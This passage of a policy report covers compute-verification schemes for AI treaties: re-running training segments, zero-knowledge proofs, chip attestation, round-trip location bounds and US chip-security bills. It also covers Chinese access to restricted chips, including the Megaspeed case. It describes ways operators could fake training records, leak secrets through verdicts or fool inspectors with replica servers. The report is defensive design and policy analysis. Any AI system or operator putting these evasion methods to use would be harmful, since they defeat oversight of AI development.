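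An operator could, for example, join genuine segments from different runs, so that only the joins are false. A random sample would probably miss a single false join, so the verifier needs a test that takes little compute and can be applied to every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. The operator could also write "training" code that copies finished weights hidden in the data instead of learning from it. The verifier could detect this by inspecting the code or by requiring it to follow the normal structure of training.

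The operator could also report one long run as many short ones to stay under the reporting threshold. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a short seed. That works for new models, but further training of an existing model has to start from finished weights, so the verifier would need to trace those weights back through the earlier runs and add up the FLOP.

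Faking is harder if the operator has to commit to the data and settings before training starts, because it can't yet know which weights a random snapshot will capture. Reinforcement learning weakens this defence because the model generates much of its own training data during the run. As reinforcement learning becomes more important, the best-developed checks cover a smaller share of the work.

Even a genuine transcript doesn't show what the model is for. The verifier can use it to count operations, which is enough to enforce a limit on FLOP. To enforce a ban on certain kinds of data, the cluster would also have to examine the data, and an operator might disguise biological sequences as something else. Inference has the same problem, because an operator can use a permitted model for forbidden work.

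A re-run can also match the record even if the operator did less computing than it reported. The operator might submit the same job twice, add calculations whose results its code never uses, or design a model whose answers it can predict with less computation. Baker and colleagues suggest searching for duplicates, examining the code, and requiring the model's intermediate results to match as well. They expect the unused calculations to be the hardest to rule out.

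### Keeping secrets from the verifier

Without protection, recomputation would expose almost everything of value: the weights, the training methods, the data and users' conversations. Some conversations might contain medical records or classified intelligence. The commitments reveal none of this, so the risk is mainly in the trusted cluster, where the verifier's equipment handles the original data.

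An air gap, meaning no connection to any outside network, stops the cluster from sending the data away. Baker and colleagues propose that the operator control the room around the machines, block radio signals and search people for storage devices as they leave. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests that the cluster could be as small as three server racks, which would make these precautions affordable.

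The verdict could still leak information. If the verifier's computer were programmed to report a fault whenever some secret digit was 1, each check would reveal one bit. A common type of encryption key has only 256 bits, so a few hundred false faults could be enough to reveal a whole key. The draft therefore has the parties agree on a maximum number of faults, and requires the operator's own computer to reach the same verdict before any information leaves.

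Shavit wants verifiers to keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that operators can't design records to pass them. But an operator can't confirm that a verdict is correct without knowing the test. A reasonable compromise is to reveal each test only after the operator has committed to its records. The operator could prepare for that test next time, but the verifier could also apply new tests to old records for as long as the operator keeps them.

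Keeping records is also risky, because some AI companies promise certain customers not to store those customers' data. Baker and colleagues suggest deleting records after a few days if nothing looks wrong, letting large customers keep their own, or storing only a sample that the verifier chose from the hashes. Each option would make old violations harder to investigate.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

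A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a calculation was correct, which the other side can check without learning the secret inputs. The operator could use one to prove that a committed model produced a committed answer without revealing either, so the data would not need to be shown to anyone else's computer.

Proving a model's computation takes much longer than running the model. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. An ordinary pass would take about 0.4 seconds at 40% utilisation, so the proof takes roughly 2,000 times as long. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, plus 23 days to prepare the commitments, and conclude that the technique is impractical. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, but a verifier that already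 has the complete answer could check it in one pass, with one proof.

Proving only a random sample of requests appears to make the amount of computing needed much more manageable. According to the 2026 draft, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a fleet of 200,000. If all of the proofs succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests were false. If every request used the same amount of computing and the fleet consisted of H100s, that share would be about 121,000 chip-hours over 90 days, well below the 694,000 needed for a run of 10^24 FLOP.

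The calculation is less certain for frontier models. The draft assumes that a model a hundred times larger would make each proof only ten times as expensive, an extrapolation from much smaller models. These proofs also use whole numbers, so they don't exactly reproduce the rounded arithmetic of the original run, and a verifier would still have to allow for some mismatch. Zero-knowledge proofs may become useful for spot checks on inference fairly soon. Using them for training is much further off, because a segment can involve long sequences of updates to billions of weights.

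### Who builds the trusted cluster

Until such proofs become more practical, someone has to build a cluster that both sides trust. Shavit proposes that a neutral third party run it, or that both sides run it jointly if they can't agree on a third party. Baker and colleagues would let the verifier supply and run the machines in a space that the operator controls. The 2026 draft would use three separate clusters with different suppliers and software, one trusted by each side and one trusted by a third party. A verdict would be released only if all three clusters agreed.

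The draft uses several clusters because it describes a chip that both sides trust as almost impossible. Researchers have hidden a fault in a chip by changing only how its material was treated during manufacture. Such a change is very hard to find, even with an electron microscope. CIVET, a system for inspecting nuclear warheads under arms control, is a modest precedent. It used simple hardware and jointly written software to analyse secret measurements, and gave inspectors only a yes or no. Running a large AI model takes far more complicated equipment.

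The draft proposes using fast AI chips without trusting them. A small, simple computer gives the chip the inputs but not the recorded result, then compares the chip's output with that result itself. A rigged chip can't fake a match with a result it hasn't received. This method is hard to combine with the quick inference check, which feeds the recorded answer into the model, because a rigged chip could return scores that favour that answer. The operator would probably also have to commit to some of the model's intermediate results, so that the chip could calculate them without seeing the expected values.

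Several parts of the system already exist. Karvonen and colleagues have released code that works with vLLM, a widely used inference program. Amodo, the firm that built the bandwidth-limiting prototype, is testing network taps and has begun experiments on memory wiping. Stock exchanges use taps to record trading, and the Frankfurt exchange has 60 of them. But a tap for a treaty would have to withstand attack by a state, and the complete system exists only as a design. The goal is to keep its cost below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%.

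### After a mismatch

The consequences of a failed check depend on where it failed. If the operator can't produce the data behind a commitment, or the data doesn't match, the operator has failed the check outright. If the data matches but the re-run gives a different result, the operator may have lied about the job, recorded the wrong settings or had a hardware fault. If the clusters disagree with one another, no verdict is released, and the parties have to investigate the clusters.

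The second case is the most difficult. The verifier can repeat the check on other hardware and with more samples before it starts the escalating requests and inspections described earlier. Baker and colleagues would also let the cluster release more detail than a pass or fail, perhaps a few kilobytes, although this could reveal part of an algorithm.

Supporters of sampling argue that a cheating state must evade every check, because the verifier needs to catch it only once. Critics of the 2026 draft replied that this holds only if a failed check is convincing evidence of cheating. If honest operators often fail checks, a violator's failures can blend in, and the verifier may learn to ignore them. This objection is serious for checks on how people use a model, which depend on judgement, but weaker for exact recomputation, because testing can show in advance how often honest operators' equipment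 fails. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for repeated ambiguous failures, so that a state can't build up a large violation through many small incidents that nobody can prove.

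## Checks built into the chips

Network taps, power meters and trusted clusters monitor AI chips from outside. A chip could also supply some of the evidence itself, through circuits and firmware (built-in software) that its owner can't easily change. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually have the smallest margins of error of any method. But the verifier would have to rely on a chip that the operator possesses, and the operator might have to rely on one designed by a company in a rival state.

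### What a chip could report or enforce

A chip could prove its identity, so inspectors could check the register without reading serial numbers off the hardware. It could also report which firmware it is running and roughly where it is.

A signed count of the operations a chip has performed would be especially useful for compute accounting, because the verifier would no longer have to estimate utilisation, which an operator could understate to hide a run. The count would not show whether the chip was training a model or running one. The length of a job is also hard to measure on one chip, because a developer can save a partly trained model and resume training on another. The chips would therefore have to record which weights they started and finished with, much like the snapshots in Shavit's scheme.

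Some features would enforce rules as well as report on compliance. A chip could block data exchange with any chip that isn't on an approved list, which would keep pods disconnected from each other without anyone having to trace cables. It could also stop working unless it regularly received a new licence, a signed message that allows it to run for a certain time or number of operations.

Licences would have to be short to enforce the draft agreement's limit. For 10,000 H100s to need a new licence before they finished a run of 10^24 FLOP, a licence would have to expire in less than three days or cover fewer than 10^20 operations per chip. Renewal would still help only if the verifier had found a reason to refuse it.

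### How attestation works

All of these reports depend on attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about itself. The chip signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A typical check has five steps.

1. At the factory, the manufacturer puts a different secret key in each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of its firmware, called a measurement.
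3. The verifier sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs the measurement and the random number together with its secret key.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate, then looks for the measurement on a list of approved firmware.

The random number stops an operator from recording a valid response and replaying it later. A related feature, secure boot, prevents the chip from starting with firmware the manufacturer hasn't signed.

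Approved firmware can still run forbidden training, just as an approved operating system can run any program. To learn what the chip is running, the verifier needs it to measure the operator's code and data as well. Confidential Computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips, partly meets this need by isolating a job so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that two states could use this feature to run only code that both had approved, without showing each other the model.

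That works best for a small, agreed job, such as testing a finished model. A data centre runs many programs that change constantly, and an operator could write code whose purpose is hard to recognise. Baker and colleagues list checking such code as an open problem, even for a verifier that already trusts the firmware.

### Bounding a chip's location

A server in a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a random number, which the chip signs and sends back, and timing the round trip. This is better than having the chip report satellite coordinates, which can't prove where it is because an operator could feed it false ones.

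maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If a server receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. China's nearest territory is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a Singapore server this quickly can't be in China.

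The method gives only a maximum distance, because cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign. Even if the operator adds no delay, a chip 300 km away might take 10 milliseconds to reply. An operator can add delay to make a chip look farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than the link allows. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't show whether it is near or far. Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip must be within the maximum distance from each one.

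The verifier shouldn't subtract a standard allowance for signing. If it subtracted two milliseconds and the chip needed only one, the calculated limit would be 100 km too short. It should also allow for links faster than ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so the strict limit for a 10-millisecond reply is 1,500 km. That limit still excludes China in the Singapore example, but it wouldn't for a chip in Taiwan. Fuzhou, a city on the Chinese coast, is about 250 km from Taipei. To rule out Fuzhou, a chip in Taipei would have to answer a local server in under 2.5 milliseconds at fibre speed, or about 1.7 at radio speed.

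This precision may be enough for export controls, which mostly depend on which country a chip is in. But a treaty inspector needs to know whether a chip is in a monitored facility or in a warehouse a kilometre away. That distance changes the signal's round-trip time by only a hundredth of a millisecond, which normal variation in network equipment could easily hide, so inspectors would still need the cameras and seals.

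Scher and Thiergart see the chip's secret key as the main weak point. Someone who copied the key could put it in a computer near the server, which would answer promptly while the real chip ran in another country. They also suggest adding a second processor to existing chips to do the signing. An owner could then leave the second processor in Singapore and ship the AI chip elsewhere, unless the two were joined so that separating them destroyed something.

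### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), combines many of these functions in one device. It pairs an AI chip with a secure processor that monitors the chip's work and applies rules the parties have agreed on. According to Scher and Thiergart, the processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job, or control which other chips the AI chip can reach. A protective enclosure around the hardware destroys the chip if it detects tampering.

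The device's rules are software, so the parties could update them without replacing the chips, for example to lower the limit on training from 10^24 FLOP to 10^23. The processor could also examine secret weights inside the enclosure and release only a verdict, so it could perform some functions of the trusted cluster described in the previous section.

The same flexibility means it matters who can change the rules. If one state controlled the updates, it could shut down a rival's data centres in a crisis. Baker and colleagues warn about verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. For example, a chip could accept a licence renewal signed by any two of three parties. But if renewal needed both American and Chinese signatures, either state could still stop the other's chips by refusing to sign.

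### What exists and what is missing

Some of the necessary hardware is already in data centres. Nvidia has sold chips with attestation and Confidential Computing since the H100, and Baker and colleagues say some versions of these features are common because companies want them for ordinary cybersecurity. Manufacturers designed the features to protect customers from thieves and dishonest cloud providers, which takes less security than resisting a state that owns the machines.

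| Function | State of the hardware | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and firmware | In recent data-centre chips | Protection of the key against a state |
| Rough location | Possible on recent chips with added software | The same protection, and servers that both sides trust |
| Licence or count of operations | Possible with new firmware on suitable chips | Protection against altered firmware; an agreed issuer of licences |
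| Rules on jobs and connections | Needs a secure processor or redesigned hardware | A tested design |
| Response to tampering | Needs a new enclosure or new chips | Reliable sensors and a design that both sides can inspect |

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues consider a version that would intercept data between chips. They agree that engineers could retrofit some designs, but think the strongest ones need redesigned hardware around the chip. In July 2025 they said the field still lacked suitable network taps and tamper-proof server enclosures.

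Building the features into new silicon would take longer, but new chips could soon make up most of the world's computing capacity. If the stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the rate Emberson estimates, today's chips would provide about 30% of capacity after one year and 9% after two. That would help a verifier who worries about the largest training runs, but it wouldn't help much with the draft's limit, because about 960 old H100s can complete 10^24 FLOP in a month. Inspectors would have to keep watching the older chips or remove them from use.

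### Why the hardware would still need inspectors

People with physical access to a machine have repeatedly defeated the hardware security that chips and servers now use. A state that hosts a data centre has this access for years, and it also has well-equipped laboratories and spare chips to practise on. Proposals for built-in checks therefore also include enclosures that show or respond to tampering, and inspectors to examine those enclosures.

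A broken chip matters more when the attack is easy to repeat on other chips. If each chip has its own key and a violator must dismantle the chip to get it, a 30-day run of 10^24 FLOP would require dismantling about 960 chips. Assuming each extraction costs $10,000, this would add about $10 million to the cluster's cost of about $30 million. A flaw in the shared firmware would be much worse for the verifier, because a violator could exploit it on every chip at almost no extra cost.

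Sensors sometimes fail, so an enclosure designed to destroy the chip would sometimes do so by mistake. If 1% of enclosures triggered by mistake each year, a facility with 10,000 H100s would lose 100 chips worth $3 million. Erasing the chip's secret key instead would be cheaper, since the chip would survive and inspectors could issue a new key after finding out what had happened. The chip would have to stop working until it received the new key, because otherwise a violator could erase the key and keep using the chip.

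Inspectors could check a random sample of enclosures, as they would with the register, as long as opening one always leaves visible damage. Good enclosures could let inspectors visit less often than they would with cameras alone. Scher and Thiergart also point out that physical inspection can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet, so an agreement wouldn't have to wait for the new chips.

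Inspectors also need to know that the chip matches its published design. China could suspect a hidden function in an American chip, and the United States would have the same worry about a Huawei chip. Baker and colleagues want openly published security designs and a way to compare them with scans of finished chips, but how to make that comparison is still a research problem.

### Chip-security bills in the United States

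American export policy is moving towards the simplest of these checks, verifying a chip's location. The Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would require this check for advanced chips sold abroad. Its supporters' main concern is smuggling. FDD Action (2026), a Washington campaign group, cited a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced type, which US rules bar from sale to China.

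The US House of Representatives' original *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification before a covered chip could be exported or change hands abroad. A July redraft, the House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to one year. It also required chips to be "secured by" the verification mechanisms instead of "outfitted with" them, which seems to allow checks outside the chip.

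The version of the bill that Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) described in November does leave that room. It would accept inspections of facilities, statements by companies, or signals from the chips. These options differ greatly in strength, because a smuggler's front company can sign a false statement far more easily than it can copy a chip's key. According to the summary site PolicyRisk, exporters would also have to report credible signs that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with it. The Commerce Department would have a year to study further safeguards, including what it would cost to defeat them at scale.

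The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026 by a vote of 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that carrying out the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031, not counting the costs to chipmakers.

The bill then became part of the annual defence bill, along with two other export-control bills, one of which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include them on 3 December. House leaders released the text of the defence bill on 8 December, and The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) predicted that Congress would pass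 it within days. It was not yet law on 9 December.

Even if the act passes, it will cover only part of what a treaty would have to cover. It applies to exports, so it doesn't require location checks on chips that stay in the United States, and it can't cover chips that China makes for itself.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia has built its own location check into Fleet Intelligence, software it announced in December 2025 that data-centre operators use to monitor their chips. The software estimates location from the servers' reports about themselves and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*.

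On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use software that lets them prove the identity and location of their chips to auditors from the US agency that enforces export controls. Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. By the date of the announcement, the software covered more than 100,000 chips, a small part of the millions in use.

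This shows that location checks can work at scale when the customer cooperates. It is much less clear how well they work when the customer doesn't. When Nvidia announced the software, the company would not tell Reuters whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A smuggler can disconnect the chips, and the verifier then has to tell stolen chips from broken or idle ones. If 1% of the 100,000 chips were offline for innocent reasons, someone would have to investigate 1,000 of them. Nvidia also said it would keep sending people to check that chips are still where it shipped them.

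### Objections from industry and China

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, replied in November that Nvidia representatives had told him they could do it. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account. Less than three weeks after Foster's reply, Nvidia decided to require location software, which makes it hard to argue that the basic check is infeasible. Protection against a determined smuggler is still untested.

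Both sides have money at stake. Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026) reported that the association fears losing exports. GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, which develop location technology, told Congress that better verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales. They acknowledged that they would profit from the bill.

China's objection is about control. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a device or control it. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. A year later, when the three bills were heading for the defence bill, Beijing denounced them more broadly as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing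 denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that they should never have backdoors or remote off switches, because hackers and hostile states would find and exploit them. He rejected a comparison with the features that let owners locate or erase their phones remotely, saying that those are optional software features under the user's control. Fleet Intelligence is less like those features now that some customers have to use it.

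The objection is much stronger against licences than against location checks. A chip can sign a random number without giving the server any power over its work, although the reply reveals roughly where the chip is. A licence is designed as an off switch, so a state that depended on foreign chips would have good reason to fear it. Open designs and shared control of the keys would reduce this fear. But a state that can't confirm what is inside the chip has to take the rest on trust, and an agreement between rivals can't depend on much trust.

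### Location and the user

Even a perfect location check doesn't show who is using the chip. The check can correctly place a chip in Singapore while a customer in Beijing, about 4,500 km away, trains a model on it. The distance adds at least 45 milliseconds to each exchange, which makes no practical difference to a job that runs for weeks. The chip's signature stays valid because it identifies the chip and its firmware, not the person logged in.

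## How outsiders have reached restricted chips

OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their computing from chips that other companies own, according to Epoch AI. Their engineers send code and data over a network to chips in a cloud company's building, and the finished model is a file that can go anywhere. Chinese developers can work the same way. US export controls restrict who may buy an advanced chip and where a seller may ship it, but for years they did not stop someone in Shanghai from using one remotely. This was legal even when the data centre was in the United States, as Tan notes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026). The Commerce Department did not issue a rule requiring licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale until November 2026, according to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*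 (2026).

### What each kind of access allows

The most open route is to rent chips from a cloud company. The customer pays for the machines by the hour and installs its own software, so it can train any model that fits on them. Some providers also offer a managed platform, where they run the software and the customer supplies the data and settings. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that customers can train models this way too, so a rule covering only bare machines would miss those customers. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that providers already measure each customer's use for billing and can cut a customer off at any time. But providers generally say they don't look at what their customers are computing.

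A developer can also reach restricted chips through a foreign subsidiary. Before the November rule, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could rent Nvidia's best chips but could not buy them without a licence. A subsidiary in California could buy them freely, because a sale within the United States is not an export. Buying gives the developer more freedom than renting, since no outside provider measures the work, and engineers at the Chinese headquarters can log in just as the subsidiary's own staff do.

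Resellers rent capacity in bulk and then rent it to others. The final user can usually train a model just as a direct customer could, but the owner of the chips may know only the reseller's identity.

In the largest deals, a local company buys chips for a data centre that serves a single customer. That customer may use the whole cluster for years, with nearly all the rights of an owner except the right to move the chips. It can train on all of them at once, whereas someone renting a few machines from each of several clouds would face the slow links described earlier.

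Using a finished model through a chat window or programming interface gives the user much less access. The user sends prompts and receives answers, but can't see or change the weights, and so can't use the provider's chips for training. The user can still save the answers and train another model on them elsewhere. The law on remote use is also less settled. The Commerce Secretary sent Anthropic a letter saying that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals. Anthropic shut off access, although the letter left it unclear whether using the models remotely counted as an export.

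### Rented chips in Southeast Asia and Japan

Chinese companies began renting restricted chips soon after the United States introduced its controls in October 2022. Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls* summarises an early case that the Financial Times reported. Two employees of iFlytek, a voice-recognition company that Washington had blacklisted in 2019, said it was renting Nvidia A100s.

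By 2025 the practice had grown much larger. TechSpot reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's biggest technology companies, were moving training to Southeast Asia, where they leased chips from non-Chinese operators. The shift had accelerated since April, when the US government moved to restrict Nvidia's H20. Tan suggests that Chinese companies prefer these sites to American ones because US agencies have more power to gather intelligence in the United States.

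Some users carry their data to the chips instead of connecting over a network. Fortune (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models back to China. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports.

In November 2025 the Journal traced another arrangement, this time through Indonesia. Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker, which sold 32 racks containing about 2,300 Blackwell chips to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million. The chips stayed in an Indonesian data centre, and INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used them remotely to train AI for finance and science. According to Fudzilla, Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres had lined up INF Tech as the customer.

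Tom's Hardware reported that lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal. The most surprising link is Aivres, because a third of its parent company belongs to Inspur, which the US government blacklisted in 2023 over its alleged work on Chinese military supercomputers, according to PC Gamer. Nvidia needs a licence to sell to Inspur but not to Aivres, which is based in California. The account of the negotiations comes from unnamed people and does not establish exactly what INF Tech computed.

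Two other deals are much larger. In one, worth $1.2 billion, the Chinese technology giant Tencent obtained the use of 15,000 Blackwell chips through the Japanese provider Datasection. Barron's reported the deal in December 2025. ARI (2026), a letter to the Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation and three other signatories, acknowledges that the deal broke no rule because Tencent did not own the chips.

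Under a still larger plan, Aolani Cloud, which investors set up in late 2023, would own and run 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia for ByteDance to use, at a cost of about $2.5 billion. Tom's Hardware noted that Aolani had only about $100 million worth of hardware at the time, and that it was unclear who would pay for the rest. According to The Decoder, ByteDance said it wanted the chips for research outside China and for its customers abroad, who bring in about a quarter of its revenue. Nvidia says the export rules are designed to allow such arrangements.

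Tan argues that INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to fine-tune frontier models but orders of magnitude too few to train new ones. The calculations in the table test this claim, assuming that each Blackwell chip is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s and that utilisation is 40%.

| User and host | Blackwell chips | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
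| INF Tech, through Indosat | 2,300 | 5,200 | 5.5 days | 18 months |
| Tencent, through Datasection | 15,000 | 34,000 | 20 hours | 12 weeks |
| ByteDance, through Aolani (planned) | 36,000 | 82,000 | 8.5 hours | 5 weeks |

The smallest deal would be a slow way to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, though not as hopeless as Tan suggests. But someone could use it to exceed the draft agreement's training limit within a week. A treaty with that limit would have to cover rentals far too small to worry someone concerned only with China's largest models.

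### Megaspeed

Reporters could say where the chips were in the Indonesian case, but the location of Megaspeed's chips is disputed. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips, imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Bloomberg calculated this from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). More than half of the chips were Blackwells. Alibaba was one of Megaspeed's main customers.

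Megaspeed could lawfully rent chips to Alibaba, but it could lawfully buy them only if it was not a Chinese company. It began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company whose owners include the central government. According to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), 7Road sold Megaspeed to a company that its founder controlled, and that company sold it in November 2023 to a shell company owned by a Singaporean. Four days later, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner. It had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023 and has not explained how it paid for the chips.

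Nvidia's compliance staff concluded that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that studies illicit networks, described Megaspeed's ownership as opaque and found that the people ultimately behind it may have ties to China. A verifier therefore had to establish who owned the company before determining which rule applied. Sending the chips on to China would have been illegal regardless of who owned the company.

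#### What the checks found

A US export-control official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia in September 2024 and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. According to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), this was suspicious because some companies show inspectors the goods and then ship them elsewhere. US officials had no conclusive evidence that Megaspeed had done so. They told Nvidia and the Singaporean and Malaysian authorities about their concerns, but Megaspeed kept buying, and made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025.

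In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its founder. These dates became public only in November 2026, in the US government's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). In December, Jensen Huang, who had led Nvidia until November, told a Senate committee that Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off after it resisted inspections, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026).

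That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's statement to the Times in October 2025 that its staff had visited Megaspeed several times, most recently that week, and found no evidence of diversion. Nvidia described Megaspeed as a small commercial cloud operating within the rules. It also confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months but did not explain why. Both accounts could be true if Megaspeed first resisted inspections and later allowed them. But a verifier relying on Nvidia's public statements would not have known that Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed.

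The visits also left most of the chips unaccounted for. Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres, although Megaspeed had imported more than 68,000. Nvidia said it had also inspected warehouses and that none of the hardware had gone to China, but it would not say whether the stored chips made up the difference. In December 2025 it said it had identified "substantially" all of the products. That would be far too imprecise for a treaty, because 60,000 Blackwells running undetected could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about five hours.

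Power supply offers a rough cross-check. Megaspeed's largest site by far was in a Malaysian complex belonging to Bridge Data Centres, which had set aside 68.4 megawatts for it. At 1.3 to 2 kilowatts per chip, that could run about 34,000 to 53,000 chips, well under half of those imported. The rest would have been at smaller sites, in storage or elsewhere. In February 2026 Bridge told its lenders that another company had taken over all of that capacity, which left the inspectors' count out of date as well as incomplete. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) raised the question of where the servers Nvidia had seen there would go.

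Nvidia's sales ban may not have stopped deliveries either. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the ban (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Megaspeed had bought most of its earlier chips from Aivres rather than directly from Nvidia, so an effective ban would have to bind every server maker and distributor.

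#### The investigations

The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. In Singapore, police found no offence but warned the founder and barred her from returning, and investigations continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Megaspeed has always said that it obeys US export controls. In November 2026 it promised to cooperate and hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, the Associated Press reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). The census would be useful if the firm compared serial numbers with the manufacturers' sales records, but counting only the chips Megaspeed chose to show it would add little to the earlier visits.

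On 8 December, American prosecutors unsealed charges against three people accused of conspiring to send Nvidia servers to China. An earlier charge in the case covers about $2.5 billion of servers. The Justice Department has linked Megaspeed to the alleged scheme (Farrell, 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*). *Prosecutors allege $2.5 billion of servers. The loss is unbooked* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reports that a server maker put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025, but the alleged orders continued, including one for 1,000 servers meant for a customer in China. These allegations have not been proved in court.

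Prosecutors also allege that replica servers were used to deceive inspectors. If so, even an inspector who counted every rack could have been fooled, and would have needed signed replies from the chips to confirm their identity. A single inspection can also fail when the chips are real, because they can be moved afterwards. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), The Information reported that DeepSeek obtained chips that suppliers had inspected in foreign data centres before the equipment was dismantled and shipped to China.

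### How much computing China gains

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing Chinese customers rent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, asked all four major American providers what share of their capacity served companies headquartered in China, and none would say. Researchers must therefore estimate the amount from press reports, tenders and companies' accounts.

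The most quoted figure comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which says that rented chips could increase China's computing by at least 60% in 2026. That figure relies on *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026). King added up the rentals that journalists and companies had disclosed and got a lower bound of about 670,000 H100-equivalents. King also calculated an upper bound, starting from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers sold from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves 16 million, and removing what the leading American AI companies use leaves 11 million. A further adjustment for smaller buyers leaves about 9 million, the most that Chinese customers could conceivably have rented. King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower bound.

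The 60% gain from renting depends on how many chips China is assumed to have already. If 670,000 is 60% of that stock, the stock is about 1.1 million. That is close to the 1.2 million that Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies for chips that China made or bought legally, so the calculation seems to leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in another 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Including them would reduce the gain to about 36%.

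ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* instead set a plausible range for each known cluster and added a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. It then drew values from these ranges many times and recorded the totals, a technique known as Monte Carlo simulation. The table shows the results alongside ChinaTalk's estimates for other sources of chips.

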